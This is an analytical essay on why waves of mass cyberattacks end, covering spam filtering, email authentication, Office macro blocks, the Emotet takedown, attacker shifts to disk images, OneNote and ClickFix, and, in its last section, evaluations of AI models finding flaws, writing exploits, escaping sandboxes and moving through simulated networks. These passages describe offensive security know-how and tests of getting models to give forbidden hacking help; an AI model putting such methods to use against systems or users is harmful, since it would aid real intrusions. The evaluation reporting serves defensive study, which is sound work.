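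Account recovery is harder to fix, because people lose their phones and sites still need a way to let them back in. In Google's data, security questions were poor at telling owners from phishers. Only 38 per cent of owners who tried one during recovery got it right, while phishers who tried one got it right 22 per cent of the time. Microsoft will stop letting business users reset their passwords with security questions in January 2027, and it now offers recovery through a government identity document and a face scan.

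Microsoft warns that an account is "only as secure as its weakest credential". By Herley's argument, this standard is too strict for judging defenses against mass attacks. A bot can test a leaked password on a million accounts in a day, but persuading a helpdesk to reset an account takes a separate conversation for each victim. A company that removes passwords but keeps a helpdesk therefore makes mass attacks take far more work, at least while a person has to make the calls.

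## Has better detection ever ended a wave?

Email spam is the best evidence that detection can end a wave. Anyone who knows an email address can still send a message to it, much as they could in the 1990s. Yet people who use the large mail services now see little spam, because filters detect most of it and keep it out of the inbox.

### Spam that nobody sees

*The mail you want, not the spam you don't* (Somanchi, 2015) reports that spam made up less than 0.1 per cent of the mail in the average Gmail inbox, and that the filter wrongly sent less than 0.05 per cent of wanted mail to the spam folder. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that Gmail was blocking more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. This implies that fewer than about 15 million a day got through, spread over a very large number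 of inboxes. These are Google's figures for its own product, and Google can't count spam that the filter misses and the user doesn't notice.

Filtering on this scale hurt the spammers' business. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, calculated in its review of 2012 that a million spam emails cost an advertiser about $150 and that each click on a link cost at least $4.45, which means no more than 34 clicks per million emails. A click on a Facebook advertisement cost about 10 cents, so many advertisers of legal products moved there. The filters had lowered the success rate p in the profit formula, as a design change would.

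Kaspersky's figures show a long decline in spam as a share of all email. The last column, calculated from those shares, shows the size of the decline more clearly.

| Year | Spam as a share of email | Spam messages per 100 other messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 82.2 per cent | 462 |
| 2011 | 80.3 per cent | 408 |
| 2012 | 72.1 per cent | 258 |
| 2025 | 45.0 per cent | 82 |

Over 15 years, spam fell by about 82 per cent relative to other email. The number of spam messages may have fallen by less, because people and companies may now send more ordinary email. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* still classes almost half of the world's email as spam.

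The wave of advertising spam ended for users but not for the companies that run mail servers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $1 for every $100 lost. It noted that the losses would be much higher without private spending on filters. That spending continues. In 2024 Google trained a new language model on spam, phishing and malware, and users reported 35 per cent fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Unlike the AutoRun change, which needs almost no upkeep, filtering has to continue, because spam would fill inboxes again within hours if Google switched its filters off.

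Filters also discouraged criminals less than they discouraged advertisers, who could buy legal advertisements instead. As spam declined in 2012, the share of emails with malicious attachments fell only slightly, to 3.4 per cent. In 2025 Kaspersky's customers encountered more than 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted attachments, 15 per cent more than in 2024 (Kaspersky (2026)). This number depends partly on how many customers the company has, but nothing in it suggests that attackers are giving up on email.

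### Rules about who may send

Design changes account for some of the decline. Email originally let a sender put any address in the "From" line. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail server signs each message with a private key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the sender's domain publishes. A spammer without a bank's private key can't produce the bank's signature, however convincing the message is.

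Kaspersky gave filters as the first reason for the 2012 decline in spam and DKIM, a standard for signing email, as the second. DKIM dated from 2006 but spread slowly, and many companies used keys short enough for spammers to crack. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft switched to longer keys only in 2012.

Mail providers later made authentication a condition of delivery. Gmail began requiring some form of it in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching its users fell by 75 per cent. From February 2024 Google also required anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them more strongly, offer one-click unsubscription and keep spam complaints below a set rate. Google slows mail from bulk senders that fail its checks, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's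 finding that unauthenticated messages fell by 65 per cent, with 265 billion fewer in 2024.

Those results don't measure spam, because some of the missing messages came from honest senders who then set up authentication, and spammers can authenticate mail from their own domains. Spread over a year, 265 billion messages is about 725 million a day, or 5 per cent of what Gmail was blocking in 2023, so filters removed far more messages. But authentication makes filters more accurate, because they can judge a domain by its history only if the mail really came from that domain.

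Brazil tried a different design change. Spammers, most of them abroad, were using infected home computers there to deliver mail directly to recipients' servers through port 25, the channel mail servers use among themselves. *Port 25 Management in Brazil* (Faulhaber and Hoepers, 2013) describes how internet providers first moved their customers' outgoing mail to another port. Telephone companies then blocked port 25 on home and mobile connections, with a deadline of March 2013. Brazil fell from first place in 2009 to 25th by 2013 on a widely used blocklist of spam-sending computers. But the ranking only compares Brazil with other countries, and spammers could switch to infected computers elsewhere.

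### Why malicious files are harder to filter

Spammers have to send many messages, which makes them easy to notice. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) describes a study in which a group tried to send 345 million spam emails. Blacklisting the sending server stopped three-quarters of them before any filter examined their content.

Antivirus software has a harder job than Gmail's spam filter. In its simplest form, it compares a file with patterns taken from known malware. An attacker can install the same software, test a new file in private and keep altering it until the software finds nothing, then send it to victims. Criminals can also buy this as a service from others, who repackage malware so that each copy looks different. Gmail's filter is harder to test against because an attacker can't install a private copy of it.

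Suppose a new version of a malicious file costs k dollars to make and earns r dollars an hour until antivirus products recognise it, h hours later. Then

profit per version = r·h − k

If a new version of the malware costs $50 to make and earns $100 an hour, a version that lasts a day makes a profit of $2,350. To make the attack unprofitable, antivirus companies would have to recognise every new version within half an hour. Attackers can respond to faster detection by automating the changes, which makes each version cheaper to produce. Defenders could block every unfamiliar file, but they would also block a lot of harmless ones.

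### Scanning macros while they run

One way to break this cycle is to detect malware by what it does instead of what its file looks like. Attackers scramble a macro's code to hide it from scanners, but the macro must still carry out its real instructions when it runs. In September 2018 Microsoft connected Office to the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which lets programs pass code and records of its behaviour to antivirus software. If the software flags a running macro as malicious, Office stops it, notifies the user and shuts down, according to Virtualization Review's *Macro Scanner To Block Malware Now Available with Office 365 ProPlus* (2018).

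At the time, macros made up 45 per cent of the malware delivery methods that the email security company Cofense had analysed. Mackie (2018) reported in *Microsoft Targets Macro-Borne Malware in Office 365 ProPlus* that Microsoft had turned AMSI on by default for subscribers who got monthly updates. Biagini and Iyer wrote in *Office VBA + AMSI* that AMSI would allow security products to "defeat macro-based threats".

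AMSI did affect attackers. Microsoft later reported that AMSI had exposed scrambled VBA code to much closer scrutiny, and that the criminals behind the Trickbot, Zloader and Ursnif malware had turned to the older Excel 4.0 macros, which AMSI did not yet cover. Microsoft then extended AMSI to those macros. But Proofpoint still counted many macro campaigns in 2021, three years after AMSI reached Office, and the number fell to almost nothing only after Microsoft changed the defaults in 2022.

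AMSI may have prevented many infections, which wouldn't appear in a count of campaigns. Attackers also had a reason to continue because older copies of Office lacked AMSI, although the 2022 block didn't cover old copies either. Still, the wave continued for years while AMSI was on by default for many users.

### Emotet's return

Police can also end an attack by seizing the equipment behind it. Emotet was both malware and a botnet, a network of infected computers that its operators controlled remotely. It spread through malicious email attachments or links, and it copied victims' contacts and messages to send convincing replies in their names. The operators then installed other criminals' malware on the infected machines.

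In January 2021 police in several countries took over the Emotet botnet, which used several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that the servers held the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020. Police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine update, which cut them off from Emotet's operators. The authorities also arrested two people, and in April German police used the same update system to uninstall Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*.

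Emotet reappeared on 14 November 2021 and was sending large volumes of malicious email again by the next day (Palo Alto Networks). According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, another botnet, TrickBot, had installed the new version on computers it already controlled. Emotet had often delivered TrickBot, and the file police had used to uninstall Emotet left other malware in place, so Emotet may have originally infected some of those computers. There was also still demand for Emotet. Researchers cited in Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* thought the ransomware group Conti had encouraged the return because it relied on Emotet for initial access.

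The takedown removed the servers, the operators' control of infected computers and some of the people involved. An expert quoted by the journalist Aaron Schaffer in January 2021 warned that Emotet's future depended on whether anyone still at large had its source code. The takedown also left the method of infection unchanged. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) found that when Emotet returned, its first new emails again carried Word and Excel files. The macro block left the gang and its servers untouched but made it much harder to infect new machines with macros.

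Takedowns do act faster than new defaults. The Emotet takedown cut off infected computers without their owners having to do anything, even if they ran old software that no new default would reach. Emotet was also much smaller when it returned. The number of infected computers stayed low until mid-January 2022, according to Lumen's *Emotet Redux* (2022), and by March Lumen's researchers had counted only about 130,000 (Vumetric). That is 8 per cent of the earlier total, although the new count covers less than four months and the old one more than nine.

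Other takedowns have followed a similar course. Users of the Blackhole exploit kit moved to other kits after its suspected author was arrested. Kaspersky reported that spam sent from the United States almost vanished after several botnets' control servers were shut down in 2010, but that by 2012 the country was again the second-largest source, with 15.6 per cent of the world's spam.

### Twenty-nine minutes to respond

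Inside a company's network, detection has to be fast enough as well as accurate. Breakout time is how long an attacker takes to get from the first foothold to another machine or to greater privileges. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest was 27 seconds. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* reports that attackers were 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. If a few slow intrusions pulled the 2025 average up, more than half took less than 29 minutes.

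In September 2026 Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, used these figures in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* to argue against relying on quick reactions. To stop the attacker from spreading, a company needs

alert + triage + decision + containment < breakout time

Triage means working out whether an alert is real. Security companies now sell AI that does this faster, but triage is only one of the four terms. If containment takes 30 minutes, the average attacker wins even when triage takes no time. Hutchins says the whole process can take days, partly because the team that sees the alert often has no authority to disconnect a machine or lock an account.

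Hutchins also gives the best reply to this argument. Some alerts, such as those for software copying stored passwords from memory, are seldom false alarms. Most security products can respond to such an alert by isolating the computer at once, and companies can also have the user's account locked automatically. Nobody has to make a decision, so even a breakout time of a few minutes may be long enough to respond.

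Companies hesitate to isolate computers automatically because a mistake interrupts someone's work. Suppose each mistake costs $50 and a ransomware attack costs $1 million. Automatic isolation is worthwhile if at least one alert in 20,000 is a real attack that would otherwise succeed. For a hospital's main server, where a mistake could cost far more than $50, it may be better to leave the decision to a person.

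Hutchins would still treat detection as the last line of defence, behind measures that keep passwords out of an attacker's reach. Detection can still catch an attacker who uses a zero-day to get past a protection that everyone thought was sound, because the attacker must then do things inside the network that security software can recognise. It is also needed against fraud that uses only ordinary features, such as an email from a real account asking a company to pay a false invoice. A system designed to block such emails would block real invoices too.

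## Did attackers simply move to other methods?

A design change can end a wave of attacks without making anyone safer if criminals can switch to another method that works just as well. People have long raised the same objection to better locks and brighter street lamps, and criminologists have tested it there far more often than anyone has for computers.

### Displacement and its opposite

Suppose a change blocks one method of attack, preventing harm worth G, and attackers respond by causing extra harm worth S in other ways. Potential victims then gain G − S. Displacement is full if S equals G, and partial if S is between zero and G. S can also be negative, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In that case, targets near the protected ones become safer too, perhaps because offenders don't know where the protection stops. S could in principle exceed G, if attackers looking for a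 substitute find something more profitable than what they lost.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, the practice of making a crime harder to commit in a particular setting. An architectural change applies the same idea to software. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. It had moved in 26 per cent of them, and in 27 per cent the benefits had spread beyond the crimes or places targeted. Where crime did move, the added harm was on average smaller than the gain from prevention.

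These percentages are a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many of the evaluations had designs too weak to establish whether either had occurred. Most also provided no way to compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented. So the review is good evidence that displacement isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence of how much crime is usually displaced.

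Displacement may well be more common online than offline. A burglar who gives up on one street has to travel to another, while an attacker on the internet can reach every target from one place, and anyone who works out a new method can sell it to others. On the other hand, attackers had presumably chosen the most profitable method they knew, so a substitute should be less profitable, at least at first. That argument is weaker if attackers don't know all their options. Criminals neglected Office macros for years before 2014, although macros would have worked, so losing one method could also lead attackers to find a better one.

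### Shortcuts, disk images and OneNote

The macro changes are the best-documented case. Proofpoint compared the kinds of attachment criminals used in October 2021 and June 2022. The last column of the table shows Proofpoint's percentages as multiples.

| Attachment | Change in use | June 2022 as a multiple of October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Down about 66 per cent | 0.34 |
| Disk images (ISO files) | Up more than 150 per cent | More than 2.5 |
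| Container files and shortcuts together | Up nearly 175 per cent | About 2.75 |
| Windows shortcuts (LNK files) | Up 1,675 per cent | 17.75 |

A disk image is a file that holds the contents of a disc, and Windows opens it as if someone had inserted the disc. Windows put the internet mark on the image but not on the files inside, so a Word document from a disk image still opened with its old "Enable Content" button. Attackers could also use a shortcut instead of a macro. A shortcut looks like a document but can start a program when the victim opens it. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using disk images in this period had started doing so after January 2022. Excel add-ins, which the company's researchers had expected to become the main substitute, remained much rarer than disk images and shortcuts.

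The 1,675 per cent rise in shortcut campaigns is so large partly because they started from a low base. At that rate, one campaign in October 2021 would have become about 18 by June. The percentage doesn't give the starting number, but Proofpoint's other figures limit how large it could have been. The combined category in the third row includes shortcut campaigns, so they can't have outnumbered it in June. They must therefore have made up less than 16 per cent of it in October.

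The combined category gives a better idea of how far attackers switched to other methods. Its growth made up for the lost macro campaigns only if it was already at least about 38 per cent as large as the macro category in October. If it was smaller, attackers ran fewer campaigns of these kinds in total. Fewer campaigns would not necessarily mean fewer infections, because a campaign that uses a disk image may infect more or fewer people than one that uses a macro.

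Microsoft closed the gap in November 2022 with a Windows update that passed the mark on to files inside disk images. By December attackers were trying OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, whose pages can contain other files. They hid a malicious script behind a picture of a button. A victim who double-clicked the button saw a warning, but could dismiss it with one more click. OneNote campaigns rose from a handful in December to dozens in January 2023. In April Microsoft began blocking about 120 dangerous file types inside OneNote pages instead of only warning about them.

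Disk images were useful to attackers for about nine months after Microsoft announced it would block VBA macros, and OneNote for about four months. Both methods relied on a gap in the new protection that Microsoft could close without removing a widely used feature.

### ClickFix

The next major substitute was ClickFix, in which a web page shows a fake error message or a fake test of whether the visitor is human, with instructions that persuade the victim to paste a command into the computer and run it. There was no similar gap to close, because the victim hasn't opened a downloaded document for Office to block. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) described such pages in June 2024, before the surge that Microsoft dates to November 2024.

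That was about 18 months after the OneNote change, too long for ClickFix to look like a direct response. But the earlier changes probably made ClickFix more attractive, because attackers had little reason to persuade people to run a command by hand while one click on "Enable Content" did the same job.

By 2025 ClickFix was very common. Over a year, it accounted for 47 per cent of the initial break-in methods in alerts that Microsoft's security specialists sent to customers, ahead of phishing at 35 per cent. SaltData's *Huntress 2026 Cyber Threat Report*, a summary of data from the security company Huntress, attributes to ClickFix 53.2 per cent of the activity of loaders, the small programs that fetch other malware. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* cites a rise of more than 500 per cent in the first half of 2025, measured by the antivirus company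 ESET. It gives no base figure for that rise, but reports that ClickFix had become the second most common method after phishing.

Apple was the first to change a default specifically to counter attacks that trick people into pasting commands. Since macOS 26.4, released in late March 2026, a Mac stops a suspicious paste into Terminal, the program for typing commands, and shows an alert. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* says the alert appears for people who don't regularly use Terminal and have copied the command from a source such as a website or a chat. They can still click "Paste Anyway" unless macOS recognises the command as known malware. The button resembles the old "Enable Content" button, but Apple aims the alert at the people least likely to have a good reason to continue. MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026)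 reported that the alert did not always appear and that it was unclear which commands triggered it.

About two weeks later, *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) described a campaign that avoided Terminal. Its web page opened Script Editor, another program built into every Mac, with the malicious script already filled in. Xhaflaire, who works at the Apple security company Jamf, called Apple's alert "a meaningful friction point" but expected more use of this technique. On macOS 26.4, the victim still had to accept an additional warning. Criminals had used Script Editor before, and one campaign isn't enough to show how many attackers switched methods or how many victims they lost.

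On Windows the stronger measures are optional. Most early ClickFix pages sent victims to the Run dialog, a small window for starting programs by name. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) suggests that organisations can disable it, and Capstone Technologies Group's *Huntress Managed ESPM Attack Reduction Disrupts ClickFix PowerShell Abuse* describes a paid product that disables it for employees who never use it. Here too, attackers have an alternative: one campaign told victims to open Windows Terminal instead, according to SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection*. Windows Terminal may warn about a pasted command, but the warning helps only users who already suspect something.

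text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026) describes a stricter barrier for files, a Windows feature that blocks risky types of file from untrusted sources and offers no button to open them anyway. The same rule would be hard to apply to typed commands, because legitimate instructions so often involve pasting them. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) criticizes Apple itself for having just told administrators to copy and paste a nearly unintelligible command, much as a ClickFix page would.

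ClickFix attacks continue. Patil, Natarajan and Raghavan (2026) analysed another campaign that August in *TerminalFix campaign deploys a reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion*, and Microsoft (2026) still names ClickFix among the ways attackers exploit people to gain initial access.

### Fewer victims, larger losses

Attackers also use break-ins differently now. Access brokers break into organisations and sell the access to other criminals, who can then install ransomware without finding a victim themselves. Intel 471, a company that follows criminal markets, identified 368 brokers in a year, with more than 4,000 victims in total. That is about 11 victims per broker, far fewer than the worms infected. But at the bulk prices Herley reported, a criminal would have to sell 5.6 million to 10 million infected computers to earn as much as one $1 million ransom.

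Mass infection is still part of this business, now often as its first stage. Criminals spread infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords and login sessions, through ClickFix, malicious advertisements and pirated software. Between mid-March and mid-May 2025, Microsoft found the most common one, Lumma, on about 268,000 Windows computers in the 20 worst-affected countries alone. Brokers then sell the stolen logins, and ransomware groups buy those that give access to company networks.

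This division of labour helps targeted attackers find the few people worth attacking, a problem that Herley thought would hold them back. A stolen login usually comes with the address of the site it opens, so a broker can search hundreds of thousands of infections for the names of large companies. Attackers infect machines indiscriminately and with little effort, and the laborious human work starts only after a valuable victim has been found.

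The median time between an access broker's break-in and the handover to a ransomware group has also fallen, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds now, according to figures from the security company Mandiant cited in FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report*. Nobody can advertise and sell access in 22 seconds, so the two groups must usually have arranged the handover beforehand.

Cryptocurrency explains this turn to ransomware better than the design changes do. It let victims pay large sums that no bank could reverse, so criminals no longer depended on money mules. The design changes are not to blame, because gangs were already attacking large organisations while macros still worked, and Emotet's macros gave some of them access. Total losses could therefore have risen over these years even if every design change had worked perfectly and displaced nobody.

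### Chip cards

Payment card fraud is a rare case in which someone adds up the losses from every method, because banks refund most victims and record what they paid. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data each time, so a copy works as well as the original. A chip uses a secret key to produce a new code for each purchase, so a thief can't reuse a copied code. British banks introduced chips with PINs widely from 2004, and shops generally required the PIN from February 2006. The British card industry's annual figures, in millions of pounds, show how losses changed afterwards.

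| Year | Counterfeit cards | Purchases online, by phone or by post | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 150.8 | 504.8 |
| 2006 | 98.6 | 212.7 | 427.0 |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 328.4 | 609.9 |
| 2011 | 36.1 | 220.9 | 341.0 |
| 2018 | 16.3 | 506.4 | 671.4 |

Counterfeit card fraud fell at first but then rose above its old level, because British cards kept their magnetic stripes as a fallback. Thieves copied the stripes and used the copies in countries whose shops did not yet read chips. Counterfeit fraud collapsed only after 2008, as chips spread abroad and banks got better at spotting these purchases. Fraud on remote purchases, which do not use the chip, more than doubled between 2004 and 2008.

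Some of that was surely displacement, but full displacement would have pushed remote fraud up. Instead, from 2008 to 2011 remote fraud fell by a third and counterfeit fraud fell by 79 per cent. Total British card fraud was about a third lower in 2011 than in 2004, but by 2018 it was about a third above the 2004 level, so whether the total fell depends on the end year chosen.

Online shopping grew enormously over the same years, which would have increased online fraud even without chips in cards. Total card fraud fell from 12.4 pence per £100 spent in 2008 to 8.4 pence in 2018. Nobody knows how much online fraud there would have been without chips, so even complete totals wouldn't be enough to work out how much fraud the chips pushed online.

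### Did the substitutes cost attackers more?

The data on malware are much poorer. Attackers who had used the same kind of macro for years had to rebuild their campaigns around disk images, then OneNote, then something else, and each change must have taken work. I know of no public data series that measures how much work, or how many people out of a thousand fall for each method. A ClickFix victim has to do more than a macro victim did, which should lower the success rate, but attackers could make up for that by showing the page to more people.

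Attackers have moved away from malware most clearly in email. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that malware made up only 4 to 6 per cent of malicious payloads in the second quarter of 2026, and that nearly all the rest were designed to steal passwords. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total amount of malware fell, and a stolen password can do as much damage as an infection.

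Some substitutes need more human effort. Criminals now call employees on Microsoft Teams, pretending to be the company's IT helpdesk. By the end of June 2026, these calls were nearly ten times as common as a year earlier. Their number is still small, at about 10,000 attempted calls a week, compared with roughly 560 million phishing emails. The calls come almost entirely on weekdays, and a growing share go unanswered or end quickly. But other substitutes can be used at scale. On 1 June, one attacker used a script to send fraudulent requests to more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The messages contained no link or attachment for a filter or a macro block to stop.

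A takedown in the same period offered a rare chance to check whether attackers moved to competing services. Tycoon2FA rented out fake sign-in pages, many of them behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated scanners. Microsoft led an operation against the service in March 2026, and by June phishing linked to it had fallen 92 per cent from its late-2025 average. If its customers had switched to similar services, CAPTCHA-protected phishing from other sources should have grown. Microsoft's figures imply that it fell from about 7 million messages in March to about 2 million in June.

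However, three months was too short to judge. The next quarter's edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that CAPTCHA phishing recovered and that email phishing overall rose sharply at the end of September.

No data series totals the harm from all these methods, and Microsoft's 2025 figures show why one would be hard to build. The company published two rankings of how attackers first got in, one based on alerts sent to customers and the other on break-ins its staff were called in to investigate.

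| First way in | Alerts to customers | Investigated break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| ClickFix | 47 per cent | No separate category |
| Phishing | 35 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Exploited flaws | 1 per cent | 11 per cent, in systems open to the internet |
| Working logins | No separate category | 11 per cent |
| Not identified | No separate category | 20 per cent |

The same attack can also be counted in several categories. Suppose an employee falls for a ClickFix page at home, an infostealer copies a work password, a broker sells it, and a ransomware group uses it to log in a month later. One company counts a ClickFix infection, another counts a break-in with a working login, and a third counts a ransomware case. The financial loss may be missing from all their figures, because many victims never disclose what they paid.

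## What does AI change for mass attackers?

The design changes described so far mostly lowered the share of attacks that succeed. AI can lower the cost of an attack, so attacks that became unprofitable after a design change may become profitable again.

In the worked example at the start, a design change cut the success rate p to 0.0002, and the attackers lost $6,000. Suppose AI then cuts their fixed cost F from $5,000 to $500 and their cost per target c from 0.5 cents to 0.05 cents. They still attack a million machines and earn $20 from each victim.

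| Case | Victims | Income | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design change, old costs (p = 0.0002) | 200 | $4,000 | $10,000 | −$6,000 |
| Same design change, AI costs | 200 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Near-complete barrier, AI costs (p = 0.00001) | 10 | $200 | $1,000 | −$800 |

At the new costs, a default that makes the attack impossible has to reach 95 per cent of machines, instead of half, to end the profit. Friction also becomes less effective, because a barrier now has to bring p close to zero to make the attack unprofitable. If the 2022 macro block cut p to an eighth, as estimated earlier, this attack would still make $1,500.

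The tenfold saving is hypothetical, and AI can save little on attacks that are already very cheap, such as credential stuffing, which needs no exploit. For other attacks, the saving depends on which tasks AI takes over: finding flaws, writing exploits, moving through a network or deceiving people. AI has progressed unevenly across these four tasks.

### Finding flaws

A newly found flaw raises p because it works even on machines whose owners install every patch. Software could find flaws long before language models existed. Healey gives the example of Mayhem, an automated system that in 2014 found nearly 14,000 flaws in a popular version of Linux and picked out 250 that were new. Mayhem needed a dedicated team and a supercomputer, but Healey argues that the new models give everyone the same ability.

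The best outside test of an autumn 2026 model is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI for offensive uses. It used 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. The model had to discover a new flaw or work out how to use a known one, with no planted flaws or marked path to help it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser and an up-to-date phone. On the easy challenges, the success rate rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra. Astra's rate on the hard ones was only 39 per cent, and neither model solved any of the seven in the top category.

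OpenAI ran a narrower test on 22 pieces of software similar to those that contain or filter programs in its own systems. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra broke ten of the 22 and Sol broke one. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November model is also better at finding flaws than its earlier ones.

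An AI model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, spotted flaws nearly as well as the company's strongest model at the time but was far worse at turning them into exploits. Anthropic said this weakness was deliberate and came from not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

### Writing exploits

AI's biggest measured jump in 2026 was in writing exploits. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, but it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

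In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues) tested Mythos Preview on three harder sets of tasks. ExploitBench, one of the three, contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. The model is given the flawed version and the patch, and a program checks how far it gets through 16 steps, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code, which requires escaping a sandbox within V8. Mythos Preview reached the last step for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model tested under the same conditions reached it for any of them.

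ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other projects. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and Opus 4.6 for 15. But the testers switched off protections such as memory randomization, so these scores don't show how well those protections stop the models' exploits. In the third test, the model attacked simulated copies of 12 smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency, and took a total of $35 million.

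GPT-6 Astra surpassed these results within four months. OpenAI reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, though the model had five attempts at each flaw and OpenAI warns that it may have learned about old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra did much better than Sol on this test and also used two zero-days it had found itself.

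In the most demanding trial, Astra had no known flaw to start from. OpenAI's experts gave it the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as helpers, but no hints. After 29 hours it had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. An attacker who already had an ordinary user's access compromised a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

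Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both results can be right, since the targets differed and OpenAI's trial allowed a very large effort on each. In Irregular's browser case, the testers had turned off the sandbox.

OpenAI's trial shows that a hard barrier such as a sandbox is less dependable now that models are good at finding flaws in it. Removing a feature is safer than putting a barrier around it. If a computer ignores AutoRun instructions on a USB stick, attackers can't exploit them, although they may find a flaw somewhere else.

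AI is also making exploits cheaper. Healey cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from known flaws in a few hours, for a total of well under $20,000, or less than $2,500 each. That is half the fixed cost in the worked example, rather than a tenth, but it was an early price. In Irregular's tests, successes with Astra cost about a third as much as successes with Sol, at equal prices for computing.

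Criminals can't simply rent these abilities from the companies that built them. Anthropic offers the same model as Fable, which is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse, and as Mythos, which is only for vetted users. OpenAI also restricts Astra's advanced cyber abilities. In tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI has further safeguards outside the model, which would stop some of the remaining 8.5 per cent.

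Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because users can remove the safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a model with Astra's abilities could be free to download between January and April 2027.

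### Moving through a network

Ransomware gangs earn the most when they take over a whole company, and people still do most of that work. AISI tests whether AI could do it by having models attack The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and starts after the initial break-in. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

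The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model soon did better. The US standards agency NIST later published results for open-weight models and an average for the strongest American models.

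| Model | Average steps reached, of 32 | Full successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| Most capable US models, as reported by NIST | 28.5 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | – |

The newer Mythos Preview also solved AISI's second network, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. The closest evidence for autumn 2026 is Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, where Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of its attempts and Sol succeeded in 27 per cent.

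AISI also compares models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task a model can complete four times out of five had been doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks. Mythos Preview later completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the test is now too easy to measure the best models.

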